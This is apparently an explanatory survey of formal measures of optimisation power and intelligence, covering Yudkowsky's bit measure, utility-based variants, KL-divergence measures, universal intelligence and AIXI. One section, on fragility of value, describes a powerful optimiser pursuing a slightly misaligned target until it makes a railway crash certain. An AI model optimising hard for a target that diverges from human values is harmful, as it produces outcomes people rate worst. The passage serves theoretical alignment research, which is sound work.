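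A better outcome never scores fewer bits than a worse one, whatever the baseline, but the choice of baseline can reverse a ranking of average scores. Suppose the baseline is the random chess player from earlier, who wins 1 game in 64 and draws 3 in 64. A draw then scores 4 bits and a win 6, so someone who always draws averages 4 bits, while someone who wins half the time and loses the other half averages 3.

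Suppose the baseline is instead a cautious beginner who also wins only 1 game in 64, but draws 31 and loses 32. A win still scores 6 bits, but half of the beginner's games end in a draw or better, so a draw scores only 1 bit. The player who always draws now averages 1 bit, while the other player still averages 3. Changing the baseline has reversed their ranking.

A preference ordering doesn't specify whether a guaranteed draw is better than an even chance of winning or losing. If we average the bits, we are using them as a utility function whose values come from the baseline rather than from what the players want.

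Another reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that finding the right baseline was "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the baseline has to assign a lower probability to getting one in the desert. But building such a baseline requires knowing how likely every outcome is in every place, which is most of what people hoped to learn from the measure.

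### An observer who already knows

Garrett Baker, who also works on AI safety, objected in the same discussion that the score seems to depend on the observer's ignorance. A programmer who writes an optimisation algorithm and understands it perfectly isn't surprised by its result. Baker argued that if the score measures surprise, nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything.

Altair replied that this was "missing the intended meaning" of the measure. The measure is based on how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed that there was *no* optimiser. Once we learn that there is one, we stop being surprised that it optimises, but our estimate of how surprised that person would be needn't change. The passenger who is 99% sure of reaching the airport can still calculate that random turns would get there once in 59,049 attempts.

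The same is true of a room-tidying robot. Suppose we think the room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy this evening if we leave the robot off. If we switch it on and it tidies the room, it scores 11 bits, whether or not we know exactly how it works. More knowledge can even raise the score. If we learn that nobody else will be home today and lower our estimate to one in a million, the same work scores about 20 bits.

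I think Altair's reply answers Baker's original objection, but the score still depends on someone's beliefs about a situation that didn't happen.

One participant suggested replacing the beliefs with a controlled experiment. We record what happens to a messy room with the robot, then set up the room in the same way and record what happens without it. But if the two setups are identical and nobody else comes in, the room without the robot will stay untidy every time, so the baseline probability is zero and the score is infinite. To get a finite score, the experimenter has to let something vary between trials, such as whether a flatmate comes home, and deciding what may vary is another way of choosing the baseline.

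Yudkowsky also wanted to use the score as evidence of an optimiser, since a result that would be very improbable without one suggests that one is present. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that this doesn't always follow. Suppose we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times, but it is still evidence *against* an optimiser, since an optimiser would have done far better. We need to know how likely the result is both with and without an optimiser, and the score measures only how likely it is without one.

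*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) argued that the measure merely restates how anyone would draw a Bayesian inference, and that nobody could use it to track the pace of AI development. Yudkowsky had already accepted that we can't calculate exact scores for most real problems. He offered the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### Finding the agent first

Demski raised a different problem with the baseline in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). Yudkowsky doesn't know which turns the friend will make, but he believes they will lead to the airport, so he can't get the random driver from his own beliefs about the city. To construct the baseline, he has to forget that the friend is a competent driver while remembering everything else, including where the roads go.

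Selectively forgetting an agent is easy enough when the agent is a friend driving a car. But Demski suspected that a general algorithm for it would need an "agency detector", because we can't forget an agent until we know which part of the world it is. Even with the friend, the score depends on what we choose to forget. If we randomise only the turns at junctions, the drive scores 15.8 bits. If we also randomise how the friend steers between junctions, the car will almost certainly crash, and the score will be much higher. Demski concluded that the measure is better for checking an agent we have already found than for finding one.

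In the discussion that followed, a defender of the baseline replied that people do this kind of deletion all the time, with meaningful results. For example, when we admire a friend's competence, we imagine what a typical person would have done in the same situation. Demski agreed, but doubted that the deletion had a satisfying mathematical version, especially one that didn't already rely on a way to detect agents.

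Demski's alternative uses the observer's honest beliefs as the baseline. Roughly, Alice regards Bob as an agent pursuing some goal if, after learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice to achieve that goal. For example, suppose Bob has seen the result of a coin toss and Alice hasn't, so she thinks heads and tails are equally likely. If she were trying to name the right side, she would copy Bob's answer. She doesn't have to forget anything about Bob, and she copies him because of what she knows about him.

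This avoids the artificial baseline, but it gives a yes or no instead of a number of bits. Demski hoped to recover a partial ranking by asking whose choice Alice would follow if she knew two people's choices and they disagreed. A reader showed that such a ranking can be inconsistent. Suppose Yves names the wrong side of the coin 25% of the time and Zoe 1% of the time. Xavier says "1" whenever Zoe is wrong and "0" otherwise. Alice would follow Zoe over Yves, and Yves over Xavier, whose answer alone tells her nothing about the coin. But she wouldn't always follow Zoe over Xavier, because when Xavier says "1" she knows Zoe is wrong.

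## Measures that count how much better an outcome is

Several researchers have tried to measure optimisation power with a utility function, so that the size of a score depends on the agent's preferences as well as the baseline.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, an essay from the 2024 AI Safety Camp, shows why ranking outcomes may not be enough to compare agents. One agent has a 50% chance of reaching the best state of the world and a 50% chance of reaching the third-best. Another reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best 1% of the time. If the four states are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, the agents' expected utilities are 5.5 and 8.91, so the second agent does better. If the states are worth 10, 2, 1 and 0, their ranking is the same, but the expected utilities are 5.5 and 1.98, so the first agent does better.

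The essay adds that a ranking makes it hard to judge performance over time. We can compare two gardeners by the best, worst or median state of their gardens over a year, but we can't take an average, because a ranking has no numbers to add up.

A measure that uses utilities has to account for their arbitrary zero and unit. Suppose we rewrite a chess player's utilities of 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a win as 3, 5.5 and 8. If the player's score changes, part of the score comes from our notation. Only ratios of differences between utilities stay the same. On both scales, for example, moving from a loss to a draw is worth half as much as moving from a loss to a win.

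### Growth in expected utility

Altair made an early attempt in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*. He wanted optimisation power to be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling, and he wanted constant positive power to make expected utility grow exponentially. According to MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, he tentatively suggested dividing the rate of change of expected utility by its size:

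$$\mathrm{OP} = \frac{\frac{d}{dt}E[u]}{\left|E[u]\right|}.$$

This measure divides the rate at which expected utility rises by its current level, much as an interest rate divides the growth of a bank balance by the balance. If expected utility is 10 and rises by 1 an hour, the optimisation power is 10% an hour. If we add 90 to every utility, expected utility is 100 and still rises by 1 an hour, so the power falls to 1% an hour. If we subtract 10 instead, expected utility is 0 and the power is undefined. Interest rates avoid this problem because a bank balance has a real zero, whereas the zero of a utility function is arbitrary.

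A better formula couldn't fix Altair's second condition, because whether growth is exponential depends on where the utility scale's zero is set. Expected utilities of 1, 2, 4 and 8 double at each step, but adding 100 to each gives 101, 102, 104 and 108, which do not double. The formula also gives odd results below zero, where constant positive power raises expected utility from −8 to −4, −2, −1 and so on, without ever reaching zero.

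### Weighting the bits by utility

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to add utilities to Yudkowsky's bit measure. They thought that achieving the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best. Instead of the baseline *probability* of doing at least as well, they used the share of the baseline's *expected utility* that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, counting utility upwards from the worst outcome, $w$:

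$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{u(y)\ge u(x)} p(y)\,(u(y)-u(w))}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,(u(y)-u(w))}.$$

Changing the zero or the unit of the utility scale doesn't affect this score. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the total utility, so achieving it scores 0.81 bits.

However, the middle outcome scores 0, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the expected utility and the other two supply all of it. The same happens whenever there are three outcomes, even if the middle one is almost as good as the best, so the formula fails on the kind of case that motivated it.

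MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected it for a different reason. They say that adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening can make the score as low as we like, because nearly all the utility then comes from avoiding that outcome.

The formula is indeed sensitive to imaginary outcomes, but the effect goes the other way. If the imaginary outcome has a utility of −1,000, the three real outcomes are 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004 above the worst. The best now supplies 1,004/3,007 of the total and scores 1.58 bits, while the middle one scores 0.58. Yudkowsky's measure, which the formula was meant to improve, gives almost exactly the same scores. This happens whenever every real outcome is far above the worst, because the differences between them then hardly affect the scores.

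### Shorter descriptions

Wentworth (2021) connected utilities to bits more directly in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, which describes optimisation as shortening the world's description in a particular code. If a code has short descriptions for places that contain a house and long ones for places that contain a pile of lumber, turning the lumber into a house shortens the description.

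To build such a code from a utility function, we pretend that better outcomes are more probable, and give each outcome the pretended probability

$$q(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}.$$

The best code for these probabilities describes outcome $x$ in $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the pretended probabilities are 4%, 32% and 64%, and the descriptions are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit, so an agent that minimises the average description length also maximises expected utility.

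Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked how this could work for someone who always wants more of something, since no description can be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth replied that the descriptions then become infinitely long, but that we can still compare them, because one may be 2 bits longer than another. MacDermott later pointed out that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already used the same construction in a theory of how the brain chooses actions.

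The equivalence is correct, but it doesn't provide a measure of optimisation power. If we multiply the utilities by 10, they become 0, 30 and 40, and moving from the worst outcome to the best saves 40 bits instead of 4. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* notes, these bits are just renamed units of utility.

A reader raised a related objection. Suppose it takes 100 bits to specify the state of the world, and somebody dislikes a random quarter of the possible states. Ruling those states out saves only 0.42 bits, however much the person dislikes them. Wentworth considered this a strength, because the person's preferences are easy to satisfy and a reduction in the number of bits has an absolute size, unlike a change in utility.

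This defence works if we count how many states the person would accept, which ignores how strong the preferences are. It doesn't work for the code built from utilities. If the disliked states have a utility of 0 and the rest have 1, the two kinds of description differ by 1 bit. If the rest have 20, the descriptions differ by 20 bits, although the preferences are the same.

### Six requirements

After these failures, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel followed Shannon's example and set six formal requirements for a measure before looking for a formula. The measure takes three inputs: the baseline distribution, the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and a utility function.

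1. A small change in the probabilities or utilities should change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should leave the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to every utility should also leave it unchanged.
4. An action with the same expected utility as the baseline should score zero.
5. An action with a higher expected utility should have a higher score.
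6. If somebody chooses between two actions at random, the score should be the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by their probabilities.

The sixth requirement holds only if each outcome has its own score and an action's score is the average of its possible outcomes' scores, as in Shannon's measure of information.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six requirements. The earlier example of three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, shows that it fails the fifth. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. Tossing a coin between the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits, the average of 0 for the worst and 1.58 for the best.

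The fourth fails because repeating the baseline scores 0.72 bits on average. The first fails because the score can change abruptly. If the middle outcome's utility rises from just under 4 to exactly 4, the best outcome's score drops from 1.58 bits to 0.58.

Yudkowsky designed the measure for rankings and never claimed that it met requirements about utilities. But anyone who cares how large the improvements are has a reason to prefer the certain 3 to the gamble, and the bit measure scores the gamble higher.

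### What the requirements leave

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then proved that a measure meets all six requirements only if it has a very simple form. Their Proposition 1 amounts to

$$\mathrm{OP} = \frac{E_a[u]-E_p[u]}{s},$$

where $E_a[u]$ is the expected utility of the action, $E_p[u]$ is that of the baseline, and $s$ is some positive yardstick in the same units as the utilities. The yardstick may depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on the action.

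The proof treats the outcomes' scores as a utility function. The sixth requirement assigns each outcome a score and makes an action's score the expected score of its outcome. The fifth requires these scores to rank every possible gamble in the same order as the original utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that two utility functions that rank every gamble in the same order can differ only in their zero and unit. The fourth requirement sets the zero at the baseline, so only the unit is left to choose.

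The three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, so the middle one is exactly as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst. It must therefore have the same score as that gamble. This means that choosing scores for the best and worst outcomes also fixes the score of the middle one.

One natural yardstick is the gap between the best and worst outcomes. Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested two others: the standard deviation of utility under the baseline and the largest possible gain.

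| Measure | Middle outcome for certain | Coin toss between worst and best | Best outcome for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Yudkowsky's bits | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| Gain ÷ gap between best and worst | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| Gain ÷ baseline standard deviation | 0.39 | −0.20 | 0.98 |
| Gain ÷ largest possible gain | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1 |

In each of the last three rows, the scores are in the ratio 2 to −1 to 5. Changing the yardstick changes only the unit, so these measures just restate expected utility.

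The yardsticks also have faults. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 widens the gap between the best and worst outcomes so much that the best real outcome scores less than 0.002. The standard deviation ignores impossible outcomes, but it is zero if the baseline is certain, as with a room that would definitely have stayed untidy. The largest possible gain is zero if the baseline is already as good as it can be.

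The requirements also have a small gap, because they contradict one another unless we exclude total indifference. If we shrink all the utilities towards zero, the second requirement keeps the score of a good action constant until they reach zero. The agent is then indifferent to everything, so the fourth requirement makes the score 0. The first requirement rules out such a jump.

With that exclusion, the first six requirements are consistent. The impossibility claimed in the full title of *Optimisation Measures* depends on a seventh, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". By "not weird", MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel mean mainly that the measure shouldn't be sensitive to things like imaginary outcomes. By "interesting", they mean that it should lead to insights that would be hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly. Neither condition is defined mathematically, so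 nobody can prove that every measure of the permitted form fails the seventh requirement. They accept that a measure with a subtler dependence on the baseline might still be useful, and call their result moderately strong evidence.

The result means that, for a given baseline and utility function, no yardstick can change which of two actions scores higher. A well-chosen yardstick could therefore be useful only for comparing different situations or different preferences.

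MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the most promising next step was to study a series of improvements, perhaps by requiring that the scores for each step add up to the score for going directly from the first distribution to the last. Adding this requirement to the other six makes the problem worse. The scores add up only if every step uses the same unit, so the unit can no longer depend on the baseline. That leaves the difference in expected utility, in a unit fixed by the utility function.

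### The least disturbance that does as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked at MIRI, suggested dropping the sixth requirement. His measure starts from how much an action disturbs the world, whatever its purpose. The action then gets credit only for the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would have been at least as good according to the agent's own utilities.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

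$$D(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)},$$

which is the average number of extra bits needed to send messages from a source $p$ in a code designed for a source $p'$. The optimisation power is the smallest value of $D(p\,\|\,p')$, where $p$ is the baseline and $p'$ can be any distribution with at least the action's expected utility.

With only two outcomes, success and failure, the smallest sufficient disturbance is the one that raises the chance of success to the action's level and no further. If the baseline chance is 10% and an action raises it to 50%, the score is

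$$0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits.}$$

Raising it to 90% scores 2.54 bits. If an action makes things worse than the baseline, the measure subtracts the smallest disturbance that would restore it, so a fall from 50% to 10% scores −0.53 bits.

This measure meets the first five requirements, again if we exclude total indifference. It also gives sensible scores for the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain changes the baseline drastically, but it scores only 0.14 bits because probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 would give the same expected utility with a much smaller change. A coin toss between the worst and best outcomes scores about −0.02 bits.

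The drawback of dropping the sixth requirement is that individual outcomes no longer have scores. Suppose a coin toss decides between doing nothing, which leaves the chance of success at 10%, and taking an action that raises it to 90%. The overall chance of success is 50%, which scores 0.53 bits, but the average of the two options' scores is 1.27 bits.

The scores for successive improvements also don't sum to the score for the whole improvement. Going from 10% to 50% scores 0.53 bits and going from 50% to 90% scores 0.74, a total of 1.27, but going from 10% to 90% in one step scores twice that.

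A more serious problem appears when success is certain. Raising the chance from 10% to 99% scores 5.5 bits, and raising it to 99.9% scores 8.5. At 100%, the score is infinite because the formula divides by the chance of failure, which is zero. Someone who can reliably turn a coin heads up therefore has infinite optimisation power, as does someone who can reliably open a lock with a million possible codes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow infinite scores in their definition, but a measure that gives both feats the same score isn't much help with perfectly reliable systems.

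We could swap the two distributions and minimise $D(p'\,\|\,p)$ instead. Certain success then scores $-\log_2 0.1$, or 3.3 bits, the same as in Yudkowsky's measure, while the coin scores 1 bit and the lock 19.9 bits. But this version becomes infinite if the action achieves something that had no chance under the baseline and that no other improvement could match. The original formula gives a finite score in that case, such as 1 bit if the action raises the chance of success from zero to 50%. Both versions can give infinite scores, so the choice between them depends on whether we expect perfect optimisers or baselines that make success impossible to be more common.

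### Doubts about the requirements

Some readers doubted that a measure of optimisation should follow expected utility. One imagined somebody who wants to maximise income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, a measure that meets the fifth requirement must give it the higher score, though the robbery may well be harder. One reply was that we may want to credit only *useful* optimisation, not difficult feats that do the agent little good.

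The two sides seem to want to measure different things. The requirements describe how well an agent does by its own standards, while the objection concerns how hard the result was to achieve. Legg had already found that Yudkowsky's measure leaves out this difficulty.

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, another reader questioned the point of ignoring the unit. The reader imagined two agents that are identical except that one has an easy goal and the other a practically impossible one. We could rate them equally, because they have the same abilities, or rate the first higher, because it succeeds. The reader thought comparisons made sense only between agents with the same utility function. If so, we can use any unit as long as we use the same one for both agents, and the second and third requirements are unnecessary.

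Altair came to doubt that utilities belonged in the measure. He argued in the same discussion that optimisation is just a system's state moving up a ranking, and that only agents need utilities, because they choose between actions with uncertain results. Natural selection involves no such choice, since mutations occur at random and some of the organisms die.

Another participant noticed that, if Altair is right, it matters much less that Yudkowsky's measure fails to satisfy requirements about utilities. But Altair also said he had been working only with deterministic systems, which follow a single path. Natural selection may optimise without utilities, but its results are uncertain, so anyone comparing it with another uncertain process has the same problem as an agent choosing between gambles. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* concludes that comparisons in most realistic settings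 will need numbers, which casts some doubt on how useful the purely ordinal concept is.

### Optimising power as an input

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by taking optimisation power as a given number $k$ instead of measuring it. The paper examines what happens when a powerful agent optimises for something slightly different from what people value. It defines an "optimizer" as any rule that meets four conditions and turns $k$, a target utility function and a baseline distribution into a new distribution.

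When $k$ is zero, the baseline does not change. Increasing $k$ never lowers the target's expected value. As $k$ grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states where the target is close to its maximum, and the target's expected value approaches that maximum. These last two conditions are equivalent if the target is bounded. If it has no upper limit, a rule could satisfy the expected-value condition by making a worthless world almost certain while giving a tiny chance to ever more valuable ones.

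Their main example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the baseline probability of each state $x$ by $e^{kg(x)}$, where $g$ is the target, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose $g$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the baseline chance of success is 10%. Then $k = 1$ raises that chance to 23%, $k = 5$ to 94% and $k = 10$ to 99.96%.

These numbers have no independent meaning. If we replace $k$ with its square, all four conditions still hold, so "twice as much optimising power" has no fixed meaning. The conditions also allow a rule that goes straight to the best state whenever $k$ is above zero, so that a power of 0.001 already gives perfect optimisation. In the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplying the target's values by 10 has the same effect as multiplying $k$ by 10, so the measure again depends on the arbitrary unit of utility.

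Cross and colleagues can ignore this because their theorems concern only the limit of unbounded power. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. Every rule that meets the conditions eventually makes the crash certain, as long as the baseline gives each setting some chance. More generally, if people consider no state perfect, a disagreement about one state can be enough to produce the worst possible result. The theorem shows that such targets exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

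For any finite amount of power, the unit matters again. If all four settings start out equally likely, the Boltzmann optimizer causes a crash 31% of the time at $k = 1$, 70% of the time at $k = 10$ and almost always at $k = 100$. Applying these figures to a real machine would require knowing its value of $k$, which the four conditions provide no way to determine.

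## Universal intelligence: average performance over all computable tasks

Measures of optimisation power cover one goal at a time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines the best-known measure of a more general ability. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could set, giving more weight to simpler tasks.

### From seventy definitions to a formula

Legg and Hutter began by surveying informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers. There were about seventy, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011). Some stressed learning from experience, others adapting to new situations or solving problems. Most described an individual trying to succeed at something in surroundings it doesn't fully know. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the definition that MIRI later quoted, that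 intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They left out reasoning, planning and memory because they regard intelligence as the *effect* of such capacities and expect some machines to have capacities people lack.

To make the sentence exact, they borrowed the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward from its environment, and then acts again. It can learn the goal from the rewards without being told, as a dog learns a trick from treats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

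Which agent earns the higher total reward can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second is ahead by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to pick a cut-off, so they admit only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. Each environment then determines how much early success matters.

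The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards stay within the limit, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should use Occam's razor and prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

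The weights also stop the score from rewarding luck. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if the answer is yes and keeps it if the answer is no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive, and so do better in this environment. The same game without the shooting is simpler, though, so it counts for more in the score.

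Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, and a crude program that records which actions have led to reward gets a higher one. Legg and Hutter intended this, but the weights fall so steeply with description length that almost everything people want done also counts for very little. A task that takes 100 more bits to describe than another counts for about 10<sup>30</sup> times less, and a description of running a hospital would be far longer than 100 bits. Much of the score therefore comes from tasks with very short descriptions. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Legg and Veness mention a later experiment in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm in artificial worlds with three to nine states.

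### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score and named it AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, giving simpler ones more weight. It then lowers the weight of those that fit its experience badly, and always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

Suppose there are only two possible environments, each with a left and a right button. One rewards every press of the left button. The other rewards the first press and then any press that switches buttons. The reward available is 1/2 on the first press, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 1. If the first environment takes 2 bits to describe and the second takes 3, their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. AIXI presses left and gets a reward, which fits both environments. It presses left again, because the first environment is twice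 as likely. If this press is rewarded, AIXI keeps pressing left. Otherwise, it rules out the first environment and switches buttons on every later press, for a total reward of 3/4.

No program can carry out this procedure when the hypotheses are all computable environments, partly because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls AIXI's perfect score unsurprising, since the score is the weighted average that AIXI maximises.

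AIXI also starts with no knowledge of its world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system already has a lot of information about roads, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### Changing the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, so the weights do too. Suppose we test two agents in the two button environments and in a game of chess. One is a simple learner that remembers its last press and the reward it received, and the other is a chess program that always wins and never presses a button. On the first reference machine, chess takes 6 bits to describe (a real description would be much longer). The second machine has the rules of chess built in, so chess takes 1 bit, but the button environments take 2 bits more than on the first.

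| Environment | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left button pays | 0.7 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Switching pays | 0.6 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Chess | 0 | 1 | 1/64 | 1/2 |

On the first machine, the learner scores 0.7 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8, or 0.25, and the chess program scores 1/64, about 0.016. On the second, the learner scores about 0.06 and the chess program 0.5, so changing only the machine reverses their ranking.

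No complexity in this example changes by more than 5 bits, but a 5-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by 32. Legg and Hutter conceded that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

### Rigged machines

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They proved that for any computable routine, however foolish, there is a reference machine that makes AIXI follow it. This machine assigns enormous weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it.

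Suppose AIXI is 99% sure that it is in this environment. If it disobeys, it can expect a reward of at most about 0.01, even if the remaining 1% of cases go perfectly. It obeys as long as it expects more than that from following the routine. It never finds out that the threat is false, because the threatening environment looks exactly like a normal one until AIXI disobeys. If the routine predicts binary digits and gets only one in three right, AIXI will follow it and do worse than it would by tossing a coin.

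A badly chosen machine does less harm in forecasting than in acting. A forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast was, so the bad choice causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and AIXI may not explore enough to correct a bad start.

An AIXI built on a rigged machine can score almost as low on the original test as any agent can. For any given AIXI, there is a version of the test on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. Every computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, gets nearly the top score on some version of the test.

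In 2007 Legg and Hutter listed "objective" among the score's properties. Leike and Hutter later called the score "entirely subjective" and AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence. "Relative" seems fairer, because an agent's score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion once the reference machine is fixed. The gradient of a curved street also depends on the line along which it is measured, but surveyors had a good reason to choose the centre line, and nobody has found an equally good reason to choose a particular reference machine.

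One attempt to rank machines by how easily they can simulate one another produced no stable ranking. We could instead require any new machine to be easy to translate to and from a standard one, but someone still has to choose the standard, and the rule doesn't exclude every rigged machine. For example, the machine that makes AIXI 99% sure of the threat needs only about 7 extra bits to run a program written for the normal machine. The translation in the other direction includes a description of the routine, but that description is very short if the routine is "do nothing".

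These proofs show that bad machines exist, not that researchers are likely to choose one by accident. Leike and Hutter consider their own examples unnatural.

### A practical test

Legg and Veness had already tried the score on a simple machine they hadn't designed for the purpose. They used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. Their test generated random BF programs and treated each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often in such a sample, so simple environments counted for more without anyone having to calculate a Kolmogorov complexity.

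The test excluded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and the test ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so an agent acting at random would average zero.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the order was what they had expected:

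1. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.
2. HLQ(λ), a version of the next agent that adjusts its own learning rate.
3. Q(λ), a standard learning algorithm.
4. Q(0), a simpler form of it.
5. Freq, which repeats whichever action has paid best on average and ignores what it observes.
6. Random, which scored zero.

In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complicated model of the world took longer to learn. The results were much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the order in which a program output observations and rewards. MC-AIXI scored higher when it planned more thoroughly, but learning from a longer stretch of recent history helped only up to a point.

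This is limited evidence that a natural machine gives sensible results. Legg and Veness called it a single data point, since all their variations were small changes to one language. The agents were also easy to rank, because every one except Random was a general-purpose learner. The order in the chess example reversed because one agent was a specialist, and this test included no specialists.

Legg and Veness had to rely on their own rough idea of which agents were more intelligent to decide that the results were sensible. They accepted that no experiment could prove a test of intelligence correct.

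### Resources and experience

Unlike Yudkowsky, Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They also accept that an enormous table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. Leike and Hutter later proved that a finite table of AIXI's opening moves can come as close as we like to AIXI's score. Choi's ratio would be tiny for a table like this.

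The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed two variants of universal intelligence in 2010. One replaces the simplicity weights with weights for the goals and environments that matter in practice, and the other also accounts for the computing resources an agent uses.

François Chollet objected in 2019 that skill at a task may come from long practice or built-in knowledge. If two students get the same exam mark, one after ten hours of study and the other after a thousand, the first has probably learned more efficiently. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes Chollet's test, ARC, as focusing on how efficiently a system acquires skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that connects the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid.

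In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved 76% of a private set of these puzzles, and 88% when it used 172 times as much computing. The percentages alone don't show how much computing the model used. Chollet and his colleagues released a harder set in 2025.

### The appeal to simplicity

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

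Their own field is the study of missing data, where simple assumptions often mislead. Suppose pollsters contact 100 people, 60 answer and 45 of those say yes. Support among the 100 could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on the 40 who didn't answer. The simplest assumption, that those 40 would have answered in the same proportions, gives a single figure of 75%.

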